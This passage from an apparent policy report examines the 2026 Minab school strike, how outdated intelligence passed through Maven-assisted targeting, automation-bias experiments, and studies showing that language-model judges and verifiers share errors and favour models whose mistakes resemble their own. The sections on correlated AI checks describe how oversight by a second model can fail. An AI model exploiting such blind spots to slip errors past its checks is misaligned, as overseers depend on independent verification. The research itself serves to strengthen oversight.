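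Niewood acknowledged that "adversaries may think differently than we do" and said the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI. He also admitted that the service doesn't really know how to model the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of combat, even for its own side. He suggested that simulating commanders' personalities might help. Chinese commanders would be difficult to simulate, because China has not recently fought a major regional war that American analysts could study.

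A more independent simulation would come from a different team, use separate intelligence about the enemy, and have a record of predicting the results of live exercises. It would sometimes reject a plan that the planning software rated highly, and a person would then have to work out which program was wrong. This would restore some of the hour's checking, but only for plans the two programs rated differently.

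## The Minab school strike of February 2026

The Air Force's trials tested how well planners planned attacks on targets they had been given. At Minab, a city in southern Iran, the target itself was wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school during the school day and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which answers to Iran's supreme leader.

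The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNN and the Associated Press have reported similar accounts, including that the intelligence was out of date, but all three may have relied on some of the same officials, so their reports may not be independent confirmation.

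### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, school staff called parents to come and collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. One father who lived nearby fetched his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Other parents died at the school. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, which the school shared with a Guard base.

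Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American. Investigators and reporters have identified them as Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have. Officials told Stewart and Ali (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*) that American forces were attacking naval targets in southern Iran at the time, while Israel struck missile launchers in the west. By 11 March, the U.S. military's own inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible.

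The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. But in July he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

The number and timing of the strikes are unsettled. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two Tomahawks struck the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify the number. A munitions expert told Stewart and Ali that several strikes seemed to have hit the compound almost simultaneously, while a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters because 40 minutes might have been long enough for someone to notice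 what the first missile had hit.

### How many people died

| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, early March | Not given | 150 students |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times, March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, by July | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |

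The two most detailed counts of the dead are also the closest to each other. The prosecutor listed 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, though it may have relied partly on Iranian sources.

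The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers, citing state media. The article probably reports the official total, 168, as the number of children by mistake.

There is reason to be careful with the official figure because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and its government has since used the number for propaganda, even naming its negotiating team "Minab 168". Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, gave weaker reasons for doubt when she told Fox News that only the regime had confirmed the numbers and asked what boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught both boys and girls, in separate rooms.

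### From database entry to launch

The school stood on land that once belonged to the Guard's naval base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance in 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, but the main database never recorded the change.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that officers at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, produced the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Times also found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. However, images from about eight years before the strike already showed the football pitch. The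 staff's images may have been older than reported, or the school may have been visible without anyone recognising it. Newer images would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

At least one analyst noticed changes to the site. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst logged them in 2019 in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school. CNN, as cited by The New Arab, reported that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but that the findings never reached the database. These accounts may all describe the same episode.

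CNN also reported that the platform used to develop targets had built-in alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike. The officials' names are not public, and it is unclear whether the alerts were part of the Maven Smart System, the AI-enabled software central to Centcom's targeting, or of another program.

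In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

People still had to approve the strike. American doctrine gives intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews a role in the process. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers would also have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something looked wrong, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. However, Albergotti's sources were describing usual practice,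 and it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison for Minab.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran gives a somewhat different account. It found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true. A report about a commander might explain why the site was struck on the first day, but it would not have shown that the building was still a base.

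### What Maven does

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions each would need. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

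Maven is a decision-support system, so Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover it.

Albergotti reports that Maven uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise relevant documents, and that these models could not yet make targeting decisions. Whether and how Claude was used on the Minab file is not public. A summary would have been no more up to date than its source documents, so if they all listed the building as a Guard facility, an accurate summary would have done so too.

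A language model that could search the web might have found the school easily. The Slovenian news article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* reports that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The correct address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, bombed in 1999, had also been publicly available, in the phone book.

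### The checks that shared the same data

| Check | What it relied on | What is known or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Main database and old images | Staff did not know the building was a school |
| Maven's target list | Main database, among other inputs | The wrong classification passed through |
| Legal review | Facts in the target file | Lawyers' advice is not public |
| Final human review | Target file, with a new image comparison if requested | No public record of an objection |
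| No-strike list | Separate records of protected places | Out of date; apparently did not protect the school |
| 2019 analyst's remarks | Signs of changes at the site | Stayed in an unconnected system |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Age of the information | Officials reportedly bypassed them |
| Civilian-harm review | Information about civilians near the site | Did not take place |

One bad record could mislead all of the first four checks, which left them open to a common-cause failure. The Free Press Journal reported that investigators found staff were highly confident in the classification. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the same record repeated at each stage.

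The other four safeguards used separate information, and any of them might have exposed the error. The no-strike list should have been the simplest. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date. He said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre had stopped its work on updating it. Bryant is one of the few insiders to have spoken under his own name.

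The cuts also affected Centcom, whose civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the group. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. It might not have caught the error if the team had relied on the same database, but the team usually also mapped the civilians around a target, which would have led someone to look for a different kind of evidence.

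### Were people or software to blame?

In March, former military officials told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said a site like the Minab base would have been on a target list that people had built over decades. At that time the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file. On this view, AI might have prevented the strike, because it can compare images in fine detail and take in far more public information than a human team.

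The first part of this argument has held up well. The Slovenian article notes that Bloomberg did not find that AI chose the school by itself or ordered the attack. People maintained the database, did not link the 2019 remarks to it, and approved the target.

The software in use may still have contributed to the mistake, even if AI could have caught it. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why staff expected this. If staff skipped their own checks because of that expectation, it was a clear case of automation bias. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

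If the alerts CNN described appeared in Maven, users overrode the software's warnings. If they appeared in another program, staff may have ignored them while trusting Maven to catch any errors.

The other side of the dispute blames speed and volume, arguing that software that prepares a target in minutes encourages commanders to demand more targets than anyone can verify. Albergotti acknowledges this danger and asks whether reviewers can keep up or will give in to pressure to approve. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask what part Maven played in identifying the school as a target.

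The short deadline came from the administration, not from Maven. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit preplanned targets differs from responding to an attack, which leaves no time to plan. But without Maven, staff might not have been able to prepare so many targets for the first day, and the administration might have had to accept fewer.

It was possible to check all of the more than 1,000 targets. If an analyst needed 30 minutes per site to look at a recent image and search public sources for the address, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or two ten-hour days for 25 analysts. Centcom's former civilian-harm team of ten would have needed five such days, and the one person left would have needed 50. The staff could also have started long before the war, because the Minab site had been in the database for years.

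A shorter target list might not have saved the school, since the Guard's naval division was a high priority. Reviewers would have had more time for each target, but this would have helped only if they had used it to check sources other than the outdated file.

Defenders of the software could also argue that the error rate has not risen, since one known misidentified building among more than 1,000 targets is close to the rate Hamre gave for the 1999 air campaign. But a strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a base may never be reported, and the Pentagon has not published how many of the other targets were based on equally old information.

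### What evidence would settle it

The Pentagon probably already has much of the evidence. Its investigators examined databases, images, targeting records, communications and computer logs.

| Evidence | If the record-keeping was the main cause | If speed and volume were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent on the Minab file | About as long as in earlier campaigns | Much less than in earlier campaigns |
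| Alerts about old intelligence | Staff bypassed them just as often before the rush | Staff bypassed them more often as the list grew |
| Target list prepared without Maven | The school is still a first-day target | The school is left for later or dropped |
| Analysts given the same file and more time | Most still approve it | Many ask for new images and find the school |

The Pentagon could run the last test now by giving analysts who don't know the Minab case a batch of old target files, including some for buildings that have since become schools or clinics. Half the analysts would get a few minutes per file, and the others would get an hour. If both groups approved the same wrong targets, slowing the process would do little good unless someone also updated the records.

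Testing the claim about over-reliance would take another comparison, in which some analysts are told that the software has already checked for stale data and others are told that it has not. If the first group requested fewer new images, the belief that Maven was checking would have weakened the human review. The logs could also show whether Maven displayed the date of each image. It would be unfair to expect a reviewer to question an old image if it appeared on screen as current.

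Both explanations may be partly right. The wrong record existed before Maven, but the rush and the trust in the software made it less likely that anyone would correct it in time.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. If it becomes apparent that the target is not one, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. Human Rights Watch describes these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

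The duty doesn't require certainty, so an honest mistake is not always a violation, but Human Rights Watch argues Minab was more than a "blameless mistake". American forces had previously improved their targeting by using several intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian environment, and confirmation that a target was lawful. If Centcom relied on outdated data to strike a fixed building, those safeguards had failed. Human Rights Watch also says nobody has produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. The neighbouring base may still have been a lawful target, but attacking it would not have excused directing a missile at the school.

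The government could reply that rechecking every target was not feasible while it was trying to disable Iran's forces before they could respond. This might be persuasive for a missile launcher that could drive away at any moment, but much less so for a building that had stood in the same place for years, especially since a web search or recent satellite image could have revealed the school.

The UN mission went further than Human Rights Watch. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had directed the strikes at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, which is recklessness and not just negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reports that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school. The mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower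 standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

The reported evidence on recklessness is mixed. If staff were highly confident that the building was a Guard facility, they may not have been aware of any serious risk. But if officials dismissed repeated warnings that their information was old, at least some of them knew there was a reason to check. The records of those warnings therefore matter to both the legal question and the dispute over AI.

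### An unpublished investigation

In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead the investigation. This gave the investigator some distance from the officers who had planned the strike. But Centcom commissioned the investigation and was reviewing its findings by July, so it still had influence over an investigation of its own work.

Reports of the Pentagon investigation's progress seem to conflict. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had failed for months to start the last phase. Officials cited by Bloomberg said the investigation had been all but complete for months. There may have been two separate reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the CNN report was about a delayed intelligence review,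 and separately mentions the investigation launched in March, for which service members had already given interviews.

In October, sources said that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the Kabul drone strike.

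Congress may force the Pentagon to release its report on the strike. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay this by prolonging the investigation, which it still described as ongoing in October. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats, many of whom have demanded answers, won both chambers and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

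Republicans as well as Democrats have applied pressure. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, also a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. The resolution ties the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection and his removal of the military's most senior lawyers.

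No one is publicly known to have been disciplined or compensated. Human Rights Watch says that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. On 22 November, an Iranian vice-president said that Iran was pursuing legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike (Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*).

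Another investigation from the same war is further along. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that in mid-November the Army briefed the families of at least three of the six American soldiers killed by an Iranian drone in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army's report isn't public either, and some of the families were dissatisfied with it. There is no sign that the families in Minab have received a briefing.

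### Maven after the strike

The Pentagon has meanwhile kept building its operations around Maven. Bloomberg reported in September that the department had rapidly made it central to the military over the past year. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running on secure systems inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa.

Palantir has also changed Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the program can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has reportedly caught some anomalies already. The addition is sensible and suggests that the earlier version did not do these checks fully.

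The new feature will be most useful if it draws on information from outside the main database. Maven could have found a contradiction at Minab if it had been able to read the 2019 analyst's remarks or a current map, but not if it had searched only records that repeated the old classification. Palantir's reported successes do not show how many bad targets the feature missed. Centcom staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence before it had this feature now have more reason to leave that job to the software.

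## Experiments on whether a second check is independent

Some of the staff who prepared the strike on Minab reportedly expected their software to flag old intelligence. Researchers can measure how much such trust weakens a human check by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. When one machine checks another, researchers can give both the same problems and count how often both fail on the same one.

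### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each with part of the aircraft hidden. The task resembles a Patriot crew's, but without the danger.

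In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch on AI advice when the round was harder.

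These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the study is a weak guide to how a trained reviewer would behave.

### Cadets at West Point

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They separated good advice from bad and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to settle the answer. When the AI was wrong, a cadet had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for a member of the public. Both figures adjust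 for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

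The 8.3 and 18.2 percent also leave out cases in which someone picks the wrong answer and the AI then recommends the same one. That person has no reason to switch, so the mistake goes through. Suppose people were as accurate in the timed rounds as during practice, and that the published rates cover all the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, as the number of observations suggests. Cadets would then start out wrong in 23 percent of those rounds and abandon the right answer in another 8 percent, so about 31 percent of the AI's errors would get past them. About 66 percent would get past the public.

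The cadets followed human and AI advisers about equally often, so their deference was not specific to machines. But the advice they received was randomly wrong half the time, and real systems are right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of deference when automation is consistently accurate. Reviewers who have watched a program give hundreds of correct answers may therefore do worse than the cadets.

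People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure looks too high. The number of rounds used to calculate it matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes people who agreed with the correct advice from the start and kept their answer.

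It is unclear how closely the time limits match real conditions. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong.

### What might reduce the bias

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, as Seattle's plan reviewers did when the city tested CivCheck. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments also decided first, so there was no comparison group to show how much this helps. It isn't a complete remedy, because some people still gave up a correct answer after seeing the machine's.

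Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that its testing was unfinished. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the description was no guide to accuracy. City officials who receive a vendor's validation report with each application should worry about the same effect.

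Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. A plan-checking program might therefore do better to ask the reviewer to measure a corridor than to explain why it passes.

Planting known errors among real cases could keep reviewers alert and would measure how many errors they catch. Limiting the number of cases per person would give reviewers more time for each. Neither aircraft experiment tested these remedies. A building department could test the caseload limit by giving one group of reviewers 20 software-checked applications a day and another group 60, planting the same faults in both, and comparing the number of false passes in each group.

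According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon has reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. They point out that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that saving time is different from improving accuracy. They also argue that AI companies mostly test their models in controlled conditions, so the results provide little information about how soldiers use them under pressure. They want tests to cover the whole system, including the operators and the pace of work.

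### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Engineers were testing whether machines fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

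Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. The paper's statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one, but version 20 failed on every test that version 8 failed. In the two-check formula, r for this pair is about 0.59, the highest value possible with those failure rates. If version 20 had been checking version 8, its own reliability of 99.9 percent would not have shown how well it worked as a check. It could have exposed version 8's errors only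 where the two programs gave different wrong answers on the same test.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Even two plan-checking programs written by rival companies could likewise overlook the same awkward exception in a building code.

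Students wrote the programs, which were short. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the main result has held up with different programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same problem to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They drew the circle through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

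Experiments like these can show that two checks are dependent, but proving them independent is much harder when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Even at much lower reliability, testing becomes impractical. If two independent checks each miss one fault in 1,000, both will miss one in a million. To be 95 percent confident of a joint rate that low, a tester would have to plant about three million faults and have at least one check catch every fault.

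### How to compute agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so their overall agreement is weak evidence of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, begin with an existing measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

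Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a1 and a2, then:

chance agreement = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)·(1 − a2)

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they agree on 91 percent, k is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 percent of questions, instead of the 1 percent expected by chance. When two models are equally accurate, as here, k equals r in the two-check formula.

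Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement, and it uses the probability each model assigns to every option. If one model gives an option 60 percent and the other gives it 50 percent, that option adds 0.30 to their agreement on the question. The researchers add up these amounts for all the options, average the totals over all the questions, and again subtract the agreement expected by chance.

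The better measure depends on how the second check works. If two programs each calculate the length of an escape route and get different wrong answers, the mismatch will alert someone. If both programs report only "pass" or "fail", two different mistakes can produce the same false pass, so error consistency is the more relevant measure.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, which scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions. If the small model was no better at written answers, the judge accepted at least 30 wrong answers for every 100 it judged, more than half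 of the small model's errors.

### Language models that share mistakes

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. That baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

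The 60 percent can't be used as r, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and the formula must also include how often that happens. If two models were both wrong on 10 percent of questions, they would give the same wrong answer on about 6 percent and different wrong answers on the other 4 percent, where the disagreement would expose the problem.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r directly by having models pick the better of two responses and comparing their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival companies, were right 92 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 66 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. The error correlation between the strongest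 models tested and the open-weight ones was 0.07.

The table puts these values into the two-check formula. The last column shows how often the second model repeats an error made by the first.

| First and second model | Error rates | r | Both wrong | First model's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 60% |
| Leading, then open-weight | 8% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 45% |
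| Two open-weight | 34% and 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| Two leading, on a harder safety test | 29% and 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

A leading model that is wrong only 8 percent of the time would thus repeat 60 percent of another leading model's errors. The much weaker open-weight model would let fewer errors through as the second check, but a person would have to settle many more disagreements. It would disagree with the leading model on about 35 percent of items, compared with 6 or 7 percent for a second leading model.

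These values come from tests where the error was picking the worse of two responses, which is not the same as passing a plan that breaks the building code. Some of the shared errors may be labeling mistakes, because accurate models all appear to fail together wherever a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their open-weight models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter less than they would for more accurate models.

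Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts such a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 test items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to fail together on fewer than one item. Using a different kind of machine for the second check may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which is a cheaper and faster type of judge.

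### A second machine or a tired human

Supporters of automation can reply that a program whose errors correlate with the first program's may still be a better second check than a tired human. It checks its hundredth plan as thoroughly as its first, unlike John Hoban, the overworked surveyor who approved Grenfell Tower's cladding. If it repeats 60 percent of the first program's errors, it still catches the other 40 percent, whereas a reviewer who signs without looking catches none.

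There is evidence that correlated checks help. When Ron and colleagues let three AI-written programs vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The other programs averaged about 173.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is the closest experiment to a plan check. Language models looked for planted errors in code and documents over 900 review sessions. Two reviews of the same kind found 42.7 percent of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 percent.

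To show that the machine is the better second check, its supporters would have to compare how often it and the alternative pass faults that the first program misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same measure for AI agents, which is how often a verifier accepts the worker's actual errors.

A city could plant faults in real plans, run its checking program, and keep the faulty plans that passed. It would then mix these with a realistic number of sound plans and give the same batch to a second program and to human reviewers. The reviewers should have their normal workload and see the first program's report, as they would in practice. Another group of reviewers should work without the report, to show whether seeing it makes people less careful. The city would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every plan would never pass a faulty one.

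The test would be large but feasible. If the second program passed 60 percent of the missed faults and the humans passed 45 percent, a city would need roughly 170 missed faults to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A first program that misses 8 percent of faults would have to check about 2,100 planted faults to produce 170 misses. The size of the test is another reason for the federal government to pay for a shared set of faulty plans.

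The existing experiments can't settle the question. By the rough estimate above, cadets would have passed about 31 percent of the AI's errors and the public about 66 percent, compared with 60 percent for the second machine. But the people were looking at pictures of aircraft, while the models were comparing written responses. None of the experiments described here used building plans. The closest they came to military targets was aircraft pictures and simulated radar data, neither of which resembles the file on a fixed building such as the Minab school.

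The model experiments also leave out faults in shared data, like the outdated records behind the Minab and Belgrade strikes, because their questions contain accurate information. A fair comparison would include such faults, for example a soil report for the wrong site, and let the human reviewers phone the engineer or visit the site if their job normally allows it.

Machines can also use separate information. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a system that looks for signs that a panel of models may share a factual error, and sends risky approvals to another check that compares the claim with evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a result on payment approvals in which a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent at the same level of safety.

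## Who can be held responsible when an approval is wrong

Even two checks that rarely fail together will sometimes both miss the same fault, and people may die as a result. Their families will want to know who is responsible for the approval. Some philosophers argue that if a learning machine made the decisive judgment, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

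The best-known version, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

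A machine that keeps learning after it is installed does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody in the building chose those settings either. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, and he doubts that society will give up such machines.

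He considers having a human expert verify every output, but rejects this in a footnote. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the program. This argument applies to a small town that buys plan-checking software because it can't hire an engineer, but not to Seattle, whose reviewers were reading the plans anyway.

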